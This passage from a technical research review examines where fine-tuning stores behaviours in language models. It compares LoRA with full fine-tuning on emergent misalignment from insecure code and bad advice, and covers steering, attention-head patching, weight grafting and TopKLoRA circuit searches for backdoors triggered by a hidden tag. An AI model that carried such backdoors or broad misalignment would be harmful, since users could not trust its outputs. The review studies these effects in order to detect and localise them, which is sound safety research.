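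They also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. Average test scores were slightly higher than with ordinary training (41.9 compared with 40.3 for one model, and 72.2 compared with 69.8 for the other). The resulting weights matched the original run's on 94.0% and 90.5% of entries, but the starting models probably already matched on about 80%, judging by the published versions. The experiment still shows that changing only those weights is enough to produce the gain in test scores.

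### "A diffuse field of tiny shifts"

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork. Verma used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning and a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Verma counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights in its matrix, and by that measure 0.00% of the weights changed in either run. Verma concludes that the update is "a diffuse field of tiny shifts".

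The two results are compatible because they rest on different thresholds for counting a weight as changed. For a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's threshold is 0.0002, which is 20 times the tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used. A weight of 0.02 that moves to the next bfloat16 value changes by 0.00012, so it would count as changed in their analysis but not in Verma's.

| Source | What counts as a change | Share changed by reinforcement learning |
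|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | More than 0.00001, in bfloat16 | About 5% to 30% |
| *The Path Not Taken* | A test adapted to bfloat16 | 8% to 64% |
| *SparseRL-Sync* | Any change after one update, in 32 bits | Over 99% |
| Verma | More than 1% of the base weights' standard deviation | 0.00% |

Verma's threshold shows that the shifts are tiny, but they could still be confined to a small share of the weights. The result would be the same if 5% of the weights had moved slightly and the rest had not moved at all. The 32-bit measurements are better evidence that learning spreads across nearly all the weights. But people usually run the rounded model, where a weight that rounding has restored to its old value cannot contribute to a new behaviour. Only a subset of the weights has changed in that model, though the subset is too large and too evenly spread to show where a behaviour is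 stored.

Verma also reports that the full fine-tuning update was about seven times as large as the LoRA update, relative to the base weights. The runs also differed in model size, number format and number of steps, so the gap may not be due to the method alone. The absolute figures are uncertain too, because the table gives the total change as 0.001010% but the changes in its largest parts as ratios of about 0.001, or 0.1%. A total can't be so much smaller than all its main parts, so one of the units must be wrong.

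Tiny weight changes can still have a large combined effect. Full fine-tuning reduced the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 0.458 to 0.222 when the model reasoned before answering. A LoRA run on a model of the same size scored 0.467. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embedding and output layers, which the LoRA adapter could not modify, but did not test this by restoring those layers.

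### The same insecure code, two methods

To see whether the training method affects emergent misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on identical data with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The results for the instruction-tuned model, as a share of all answers, were:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
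| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code results pool four seeds, while the medical results come from one. In the version without instruction tuning, training on insecure code gave 1.8% with LoRA and 0.1% with full fine-tuning, so the difference does not depend on instruction tuning.

The fully fine-tuned model mostly answered in code, which the scoring did not count as misaligned, and this could have lowered its measured misalignment rate. However, its prose answers were also misaligned less often than LoRA's in one pair of comparable runs. In the full fine-tuning run, 702 of 800 answers were code and 87 were coherent prose, of which at most one was misaligned. In the LoRA run, about 6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. At that rate, a set of 87 answers would contain at most one misaligned answer about 3% of the time.

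A gentler full fine-tuning run is more informative because it produced 429 coherent prose answers. Only 1.6% of these were misaligned, so the preference for code does not explain most of the difference. But the run gave seven misaligned answers out of 800, compared with one for its secure-code control, so full fine-tuning on insecure code may cause a little misalignment under some settings.

The original runs also used different training programs and learning rates. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the adapter with the same program, optimiser and learning rate as the full model, 3.5% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.1% of the full model's. The full model's rate was at most 0.75% at all eight checkpoints, including step 11, when most answers were still prose, so it did not pass through a misaligned phase and recover.

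The medical results show that full fine-tuning is not always safe. Misalignment also spread after full fine-tuning on risky financial advice (13.9%) and extreme sports advice (6.4%), averaged over the versions with and without instruction tuning. Independent ratings of how openly harmful the data was do not explain this order. Bad medical advice caused the most misalignment but had the lowest rating of the advice sets, while extreme sports advice had the highest.

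### The transplanted direction

Drake and Eberstadt then looked for a direction behind the misaligned answers. They subtracted a LoRA model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. If d is the length of that direction's vector of coordinates and P is the direction scaled to length one, they measured how strongly an update wrote along it as

‖PᵀΔW‖²/(‖ΔW‖²/d).

LoRA concentrated its update along the misalignment direction more than full fine-tuning did. On this measure, a random update would score 1. LoRA scored 3.7 when trained on insecure code and 1.7 on secure code, while full fine-tuning scored about 1.4 on both.

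They also transplanted the direction by adding it to the activations of a model that shared only its original pretraining with the source model. On average over three seeds, 2.8% of that model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. On 20 new questions, a transplant into the pretrained model produced 6.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with nothing added.

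The direction can therefore cause some misalignment without the rest of the original update. But in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, it produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, although the separately built "evil persona" vector worked there at the same strength. One possible reason, which Drake and Eberstadt did not test, is that a direction taken from a fine-tuned model includes features that do not correspond to misalignment in its parent model.

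### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain the results by how far the training task is from broad misalignment in the model's representations and how much capacity the training method has to learn the task separately. Insecure code is far from broad misalignment. A small adapter has little capacity to learn it separately, so it amplifies an existing misaligned persona that also makes insecure code more likely. Full fine-tuning can learn the coding habit without amplifying the persona. Bad medical advice is close to broad misalignment, so learning it tends to cause misalignment with either method.

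*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features already common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning favours simple ones. This is a related reason why the methods might differ. It fits the idea of an adapter reusing an existing persona, although the finding concerns fine-tuning in general.

The best evidence for the account comes from the training loss. Before fine-tuning, moving the activations towards the misalignment direction made insecure code easier to predict. The slope of the loss was −0.52, compared with −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, which is consistent with the model having learned another solution. Ranking the four harmful datasets by the size of this slope after full fine-tuning gave the same order as ranking them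 by misalignment rate, although with only four datasets this would happen by chance one time in 24.

The size of the update doesn't explain the difference. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty that kept the fully fine-tuned weights close to their starting values. Broad misalignment stayed at about 1% even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code.

Distance is the weakest part of the account, because the geometric measure used for it barely distinguished medical advice from code. The account also has to explain why insecure code strongly misaligns GPT-4o. One proposed explanation is that code may be closer to misalignment in that model, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure this, and the published work does not specify whether fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights.

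### When steering away made misalignment worse

If the misalignment direction causes the behaviour, subtracting it during training might seem like a good way to prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried this during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then stopped subtracting it before testing. Misalignment increased in all three seeds at both model sizes:

| Model | No steering | Steering away | Random direction |
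|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

They attribute this to training compensating for the steering. Suppose fitting the medical data requires the activations to move 3 units along the direction. If steering subtracts 2 units, training must make the weights add 5, and all 5 remain when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues' preventative steering uses the same effect in reverse by adding an unwanted direction during training, so that the weights need to add less of it.

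Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and misalignment stayed at 0.5%. They take this as evidence that steering towards the direction can't install the behaviour. But if training compensates for the steering, it should make the weights less likely to learn the direction, so this experiment is a weak test of their claim.

Removing the direction did help in LoRA training on insecure code. They erased each activation's component along the direction during training, but not during testing. Misalignment fell from about 5% to between 0.8% and 1.6% in three seeds, while erasing a random direction had little effect. They conclude that removing the direction works when the direction is a shortcut to a distant task, and can backfire when it is part of the solution.

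That conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the training data. One used LoRA and the other full fine-tuning, and they acted on different layers. Erasing a component also differs from subtracting a fixed amount, because changes to the weights can't restore a component that the program erases at every step. A fair test would use the same intervention on both datasets.

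Changing the prompt worked better for insecure code. When the training prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, a method called inoculation, models trained with LoRA gave no misaligned answers in any of three seeds. The share of coherent code also rose from 65% to 87%, but the models became less likely to write insecure code, the task they were meant to learn.

### The effect of adapter rank

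If limited capacity causes misalignment, a higher rank should reduce it. In single runs of a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Drake and Eberstadt measured 10.4% misaligned answers at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The effect did not appear in the 7-billion and 14-billion versions, which stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

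Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, found a different pattern after training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then declined, while the loss on new insecure code kept falling as rank increased. Cundy had predicted a peak, reasoning that a very low-rank adapter would learn too little to change the model's personality, while a very high-rank one could learn the task without changing it.

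The peak is not well established. The average rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the questions. Above rank 192, Cundy stored the model at 4-bit precision to fit it in memory, so those runs differ from the others in precision as well as rank. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, which suggests that limited capacity was not the only cause.

The two studies may disagree partly because rank also affects how much an adapter learns in a fixed number of steps. Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at three learning rates. Ordered by training loss, the results were:

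| Rank | Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Among coherent prose answers, misalignment rises and then falls as the loss decreases. A peak at an intermediate rank could therefore reflect an intermediate amount of learning, and its position would depend on the learning rate and the length of the run. The pattern comes from six runs with one seed each, so it needs to be tested with more seeds. It also differs from the results of Zhang and colleagues, who usually found that misalignment keeps increasing as the loss falls.

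The amount of learning doesn't explain the whole difference in misalignment between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning reached a loss of 0.159, close to the rank-64 LoRA adapter's 0.155. The fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 0.75% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the model with the adapter.

### When an adapter is a fair stand-in

A LoRA adapter is a reasonable substitute for full fine-tuning in tests of whether openly harmful advice causes broad misalignment. Both methods produced similar rates of misalignment with medical advice, and Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on harmful text also misaligned Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. But in Qwen2.5-32B the two methods gave different results when the harm was hidden in a narrow task such as coding, so results from one method should not be assumed to hold for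 the other in that setting.

Adapters are also less reliable for questions about timing or location. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, activation drift levelled off much sooner with full fine-tuning, so the onset time measured with one method may not apply to the other. An adapter can change only the matrices it is attached to, and it may add intruder dimensions that full fine-tuning would not. Raising the rank makes the adapter less restrictive, but even at rank 64 the activations moved away from the misalignment direction less strongly than with full fine-tuning.

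If developers will deploy a model trained with LoRA, researchers should study the adapter itself. Otherwise, a full fine-tuning run with a matched control is worth the extra computing time before applying an adapter result to ordinary training. Researchers should compare the two methods at similar training loss as well as at the same step, and in the model they want to draw conclusions about. A smaller model can be misleading, since the effect of LoRA rank in the 32-billion-parameter model did not appear in the 7-billion or 14-billion versions.

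## Testing which layers, heads and parameters carry a behaviour

Zhao and colleagues found that the layers that change most in fine-tuning are not always the best ones to train. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 37.5% on GSM8K when they put adapters in only one fifth of its layers, and 28% when they put adapters in all of them. This result helps in choosing which layers to train, but it does not show where ordinary fine-tuning stores the skill.

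It is unclear which fifth of the layers was best. The paper calls it "upper-middle" but writes it as 01000, in a notation where 10000 is the bottom fifth, so it was probably the second fifth from the bottom. The best placement also varied with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it was the middle three fifths (30%, compared with 27% for all layers). In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was two of the middle fifths (32%, compared with 29%). Choosing the best of several placements by test score tends to exaggerate its advantage, which matters more for these three-point gaps than for the larger one.

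*L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) trained one layer of Llama2-7B at a time on mathematics and found instead that training higher layers improved scores the most. In another experiment, training only the two lowest layers left accuracy on simple arithmetic word problems at 3.3%, while training only the two highest raised it to 13.4%. The size of the weight changes under ordinary LoRA was also only weakly related to where causal tracing located the relevant knowledge. The two studies differ in model, data and number of trained layers, so both results may be right, but training the middle layers is not always best.

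### Keeping and removing parts of an update

To locate a behaviour in a model that has already learned it, researchers have to alter the model after training. Let f(S) be the rate of the behaviour when the parts in a set S have their fine-tuned weights and everything else has its base weights. Then f(none) is the base model's rate and f(all) is the fine-tuned model's. Two scores follow:

sufficiency of S = (f(S) − f(none))/(f(all) − f(none))

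necessity of S = (f(all) − f(all except S))/(f(all) − f(none)).

Neither score is enough alone, because parts of a model can compensate for each other. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, its base model never does, and the changes to either of two layers would alone produce a rate of 35%. Resetting one layer lowers the rate only to 35%, which gives that layer a necessity of 12.5%. A researcher who resets layers one at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters. They would need to reset both together, or keep the changes to each one alone, to see that each layer is a backup component for the other.

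If two layers have to work together, by contrast, each has a necessity of 100% and a sufficiency of zero.

The coarsest of these tests swaps blocks of layers between models. When Zhao and colleagues did this with a base and a fine-tuned model, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 0.003. It fell slightly for swaps of the first and last fifths of the layers and rose for some middle layers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about 0.004. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but differences this small are still weak evidence about where a behaviour is stored.

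Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects were small because the two models' internal representations were so similar. A swap can only locate a behaviour on which the models clearly differ, because both scores are mostly noise when f(all) − f(none) is close to zero. Emergent misalignment suits this test better than general knowledge, because ordinary base models almost never show emergent misalignment.

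### Switching off parts of an adapter

With LoRA, a researcher can restore the base weights of any matrix by setting its part of the adapter to zero. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with a model trained to reason. They fitted rank-1 adapters to all seven weight matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. They then switched off all its attention parts or all its MLP parts:

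| Benchmark | Base model | Whole adapter | Attention parts off | MLP parts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The MLP parts mattered most on all three benchmarks, but only MATH500 gives strong evidence of this. Switching off the attention parts reduced the number of correct answers on its 500 problems by 5, while switching off the MLP parts reduced it by 33. On GPQA-Diamond, either change removed most of the improvement, and the results differed by only two of 198 questions. AIME has only 30 problems, too few to give strong evidence. The comparison is also uneven because the MLP matrices are larger and their adapters have three times as many parameters as the attention ones.

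Ward and colleagues also switched off one component at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, out of 64, had the greatest effect. This measure counts any change in the output, whether or not it affects reasoning.

A study from November 2026 used the same kind of test to separate two behaviours within one adapter. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. They inserted an arbitrary rule into the 1,477 expert games used for training: the player always types "inventory" just before the winning move. They then kept only part of the trained adapter and had the model play 60 games:

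| Part of the adapter kept | Games won | Games won while following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90% | 90% |
| MLP parts | 92% | 92% |
| Attention parts | 77% | 7% |
| Layers 0–8 | 48% | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 | 50% | 48% |

With only the adapter's attention parts, the model still won most games but nearly always ignored the rule. With only the MLP parts, it won most games and followed the rule. The adapter has no other parts, so keeping only the attention parts is the same as removing the MLP parts. The MLP parts were therefore both sufficient and necessary for following the rule.

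The results by layer are less clear. With only layers 19 to 27, the model won just half its games but followed the rule in almost all of those wins. With layers 9 to 18, it won far more often but followed the rule in about 63% of its wins. No single band of layers accounted for the whole rule. With 60 games, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

In both studies, the sufficiency scores for the two kinds of parts would total 100% if the parts' effects simply added up. A lower total suggests that the parts depend on each other, and a higher one suggests that either can partly substitute for the other. For the game, the calculation uses a base model that wins about 13% of development games and never follows the rule.

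| Behaviour | MLP parts alone | Attention parts alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50% | −38% | 13% |
| MATH500 | 87% | 13% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 28% | 17% | 45% |
| Winning games | 103% | 83% | 186% |
| Following the rule | 102% | 8% | 110% |

Winning is the clearest case of backup, since either kind of part is nearly enough on its own. The rule depends almost entirely on the MLP parts. Performance on GPQA-Diamond seems to require both kinds together.

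Removing part of an adapter also creates a model that training never produced. The remaining parts were trained together with the missing ones and may lower performance without them. This is one possible reason the reasoning model did worse on AIME than its base model when the adapter's MLP parts were off. Some parts may lower performance even in the complete adapter. With a second ALFWorld adapter, trained without the rule, the model won 97% of development games using only the MLP parts and 77% using the whole adapter. Swadha and colleagues describe differences of a few games as noise, but this difference is about 12 games in 60.

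### Finding attention heads that three misaligned models share

In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir tested individual attention heads. They used rank-32 LoRA to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. On 168 prompts unrelated to the training topics, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

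To find the heads responsible, they first needed something to trace. They took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and ran each model over both answers. If h̄ᵢ is the average residual stream over the tokens of an answer to prompt i, the misalignment direction at a given layer is

v = (1/50) Σᵢ (h̄ᵢ(misaligned) − h̄ᵢ(aligned)).

This direction may also reflect differences in content or style between the answers, so Haseeb and Tahir use it to search for heads but not to measure misalignment.

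They then chose layer 23 of 36 to look for the direction. At that layer, the cosine between the direction and the activations at the end of the prompt was higher in the fine-tuned models than in the base model, by 0.076 for the medical model, 0.087 for the financial one and 0.073 for the sports one. It was higher on all ten prompts they used for this step. Adding the direction at that layer also produced more misaligned answers. In the sports model, for example, the number rose from 30 to 48 out of 80.

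Next they scored every head in the layers before layer 23. They ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt, replaced one head's output in the base model with its output from the fine-tuned model, and let the rest of the base model continue as usual. The head's score is

R = cos(h_patched, v) − cos(h_base, v),

where both values of h come from layer 23 of the base model, with and without the replacement. A high score means that this one head moves the base model noticeably towards the misalignment direction.

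With 16 heads in each of 23 layers, each model had 368 candidate heads. Haseeb and Tahir kept the five with the highest scores in each model, and three heads were in the top five for all three models: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 (counting from zero). This overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads, and three random sets of five from those 96 would have an average of about 0.014 heads in common (96 × (5/96)³).

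But the overlap could have a cause other than misalignment. The three models share a base model and have nearly the same training settings, so a head with a strong influence on layer 23 might score highly after any fine-tuning. Scoring the heads of a model trained on good medical advice would test this. In a related check on such a model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical model's five heads with their base versions, and the preference margin barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147.

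Copying all five heads together into the base model produced 22% of the full shift towards the direction for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. The heads alone therefore produce only part of the shift, even though they were selected using that direction.

### Replacing the heads while the model answers

For the main test, Haseeb and Tahir did the reverse. While a misaligned model wrote an answer, they ran the base model on the same text and, at every token, replaced the outputs of the misaligned model's five selected heads with the outputs of the same heads in the base model. They used nine new prompts and sampled 16 answers to each.

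| Training data | Misaligned answers, model unchanged | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Share of misalignment left with selected heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 59% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 25% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 27% |

The random heads are a control, because replacing any five heads might disturb a model enough to change its answers. The random column is an average over ten sets of heads for each model. Each set had the same number of heads in the same layers as the selected set, but none of the selected heads. The selected heads gave the lowest rate in all three models. If they were no different from the random heads, the chance of this happening in any one model would be about 1 in 11. The answers also remained at least as coherent as before.

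The effect was weakest in the medical model, where random replacement accounted for 5.4 points of the 16-point fall, leaving 10.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). All these intervals come from resampling nine prompts, and each model came from a single training run. The results are good evidence that these heads matter on these prompts, but new prompts and seeds could give quite different percentages.

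More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, as did about a quarter of the other models' misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir searched only attention heads, although their adapters also changed the MLP blocks. The MLP parts mattered most in the reasoning and game-playing adapters, so they are an obvious place to look for the remaining misalignment. Other heads may also act as backups for the five heads.

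The experiment also does not show which weights store the misalignment. A head's output can change because fine-tuning altered the head's own weights or because earlier layers changed its inputs, and replacing the output removes both effects. Resetting only the head's weights would separate the two effects, but not perfectly in Qwen2.5-3B. Groups of eight heads share key and value weights in this model, so a researcher cannot reset those weights for one head alone.

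Finally, Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads have the same function in each model. They copied the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another and measured the preference margin on fixed answers. On a scale where the base model's head outputs score 0% and the receiving model's own score 100%, the copied outputs scored between 59% (medical to financial) and 119% (sports to medical). The heads seem to be partly interchangeable, at least on this measure. However, the changes in the margin were small, about 0.06 to 0.12, and the experiment did not test whether the copied outputs lead to misaligned answers.

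### Following circuits across checkpoints

Heads and MLP blocks work in combination, so some researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that perform a task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Pythia-1.4B five kinds of mathematics problem and looked for a circuit in the original model and at ten later training checkpoints.

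In such a circuit, the nodes are components such as attention heads, and each edge carries one node's output to another. To score an edge, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a problem and on a corrupted version of it, for instance with the addition sign changed to subtraction. They multiplied the resulting change in the edge's activation by the gradient of the loss, averaged over several points between the two versions. This estimates the effect of patching each edge without having to patch them one by one. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges as the circuit.

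On most tasks, the circuits matched the full model's performance to within 20% at every checkpoint, including before fine-tuning. A circuit scores well on this measure if it performs as the full model does, even when the full model performs badly. Before fine-tuning, for example, the model's accuracy on one set of addition and subtraction problems was only 18.3%.

The circuits changed less and less as training went on. Relative to their numbers in the initial circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes between checkpoints. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. Part of the difference may come from how the circuit is defined. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so edges would be replaced faster even if the changes were random. Edges close to the 5% cut-off can also enter or leave because of tiny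 changes in their scores. Comparing circuits found from two separate samples of problems at the same checkpoint would show how much of the change is noise.

A later experiment gives better evidence that the edge changes are meaningful. The researchers identified the five layers where edges had changed most, then trained a new adapter with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. Averaged over five seeds, it scored 82.7% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the average scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. Extra capacity therefore helped more in the layers whose edges had changed most, but finding those layers required a complete fine-tuning run first.

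None of these studies tracked misalignment in this way. Repeating the head replacement at checkpoints before and after misalignment first appears would show whether the heads that matter in the finished model already mattered then.

### Grafting individual weights

Grafting can test individual weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced the formula on which later sparse methods build:

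θ_grafted = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base.

θ is the list of all the model's weights, γ is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's three weights from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, −0.3, 0.4). With the mask (0, 0, 1), only the third weight comes from the fine-tuned model, and the result is (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). The formula amounts to adding γ ⊙ ΔW to the base model's weights, so it is a sufficiency test in which S can be any set of weights.

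There are far too many possible masks to try them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues started with the weights that had changed most and let each entry of the mask take any value between 0 and 1. They adjusted the mask by gradient descent for 100 steps to reduce the task loss, keeping both sets of model weights fixed.

In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the researchers found grafts of fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01%) that kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on each of 13 tasks. On one sentiment test, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, the scores were 84.7% and 88.0%. Equally small grafts did much worse when the researchers chose the weights at random or took the ones that had changed most.

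These results show that a tiny part of an update can be sufficient, but searching for the mask is itself a kind of training. There are roughly 2¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so the search might assemble a good classifier from changes that were spread throughout the model. This can be checked by fitting a mask in the same way to the update from a matched control run. If that graft also performs the task, the mask does not show where fine-tuning put the skill.

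Panigrahi and colleagues found good sparse grafts after training with plain stochastic gradient descent but not with AdamW, which is more commonly used for language models. Adding a penalty on the total change in the weights made sparse grafts possible with AdamW too. How localised a skill is may therefore depend on how the model learned it.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, improved the search by penalising larger masks directly. Across twelve language tasks, they recovered 99% of fine-tuned performance with 1% of the weights. For most pairs of tasks, the two masks shared less than 5% of their combined weights. That overlap could still be well above the 0.5% or so expected from two random masks of this size. The masks for four sentiment tasks overlapped more.

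He et al. report that the selected weights were predominantly in LayerNorm, the parameters that rescale the activations around each block. This cannot be true of a 1% mask in RoBERTa-base, which selects about a million weights, because LayerNorm has fewer than 40,000. They presumably mean that the search selected a larger share of the LayerNorm parameters than of any other kind. A standard LoRA adapter leaves LayerNorm frozen, so it would have to store the same skill elsewhere.

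### TopKLoRA, an adapter designed for location tests

Instead of searching for a sparse part of a finished update, researchers can train an adapter that is sparse from the start. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, replaced the usual LoRA addition with

(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax)).

Ax is a list of r numbers, one for each of the adapter's components. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and TopK then sets all but the k largest to zero. With r = 64 and k = 8, at most eight of the 64 components act on any one token. Each component has a row of A that determines when it acts and a column of B that determines what it adds.

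These two steps remove most of the ambiguity in ordinary LoRA's factors, so it makes sense to study individual components. However, the addition is no longer a fixed matrix, so developers cannot merge it into the base weights.

Masiak and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained small models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a special tag before the instruction and a repeated hateful phrase as the answer. They then ranked the components by how much they contributed to the difference between prompts with and without the trigger, and tested increasingly large sets of the top-ranked components.

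A set had to pass two tests on 1,000 prompts. Removing it had to stop the backdoor every time, and keeping it alone had to preserve the backdoor to within two standard errors. The smallest set that passed both counted as the circuit. The researchers also removed random sets of the same size. The medians over five seeds were:

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit as share of adapter, LoRA | Circuit as share of adapter, TopKLoRA | Backdoor rate after removing random set, LoRA | Backdoor rate after removing random set, TopKLoRA |
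|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |

Every ordinary LoRA circuit passed both tests, but in five of the six set-ups, removing an equally large random set also stopped the backdoor. In those five, passing the tests therefore didn't show that the circuit localised the behaviour. A set that contains most of an adapter will often pass such tests because of its size alone. The TopKLoRA circuits were much smaller, and in five of six set-ups removing a random set left the backdoor largely intact.

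Stopping the backdoor took far fewer components than reproducing it. In TopKLoRA, removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of the components searched was enough to stop it, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% in ordinary LoRA. If several components have to work together, removing one may stop the behaviour, but reproducing it requires all of them. An estimate of how much of the model carries a behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

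### Checking the search against a known location

Masiak and colleagues also trained models with backdoors in known locations. In nine layers of Gemma-2-2b, they let examples with the trigger update only the first few of the 64 components attached to each matrix, while ordinary examples could update all of them. When the backdoor could use eight components per matrix, a median of 98% of the circuit found by the search was in the permitted set, compared with 12.5% by chance. When it could use only two, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. The search found the right region, but it also included many components from outside when the region was small.

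These models also had several circuits that could produce the backdoor. Removing the permitted set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model. Keeping only that set preserved the backdoor well enough to pass a sufficiency test in just 2 of 11 models, but a smaller selection from it passed in all 11. The backdoor rate was close to 100% with the best 10 to 30 components and fell as the researchers added more. Some of the added components apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. A set can therefore contain everything the behaviour needs and still fail a sufficiency test, and finding one sufficient set does not rule out others.

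This search would be harder to run on emergent misalignment than on this backdoor. It relies on pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger and on a fixed phrase that is easy to detect, while broad misalignment has no single trigger and takes many forms. Researchers would also have to check that a sparse adapter causes misalignment about as often as an ordinary one, because changing only the rank of a LoRA adapter changed the misalignment rate in Qwen2.5-32B.

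## Reading a learned behaviour from the weight update

To calculate sufficiency or necessity, a researcher has to know which behaviour to measure. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often doesn't know this, because many developers publish weights without the training data and thousands of test prompts can fail to trigger a backdoor. If the base model is also public, the researcher can still calculate ΔW and search it for signs of what the model learned.

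### Singular vectors as alarms

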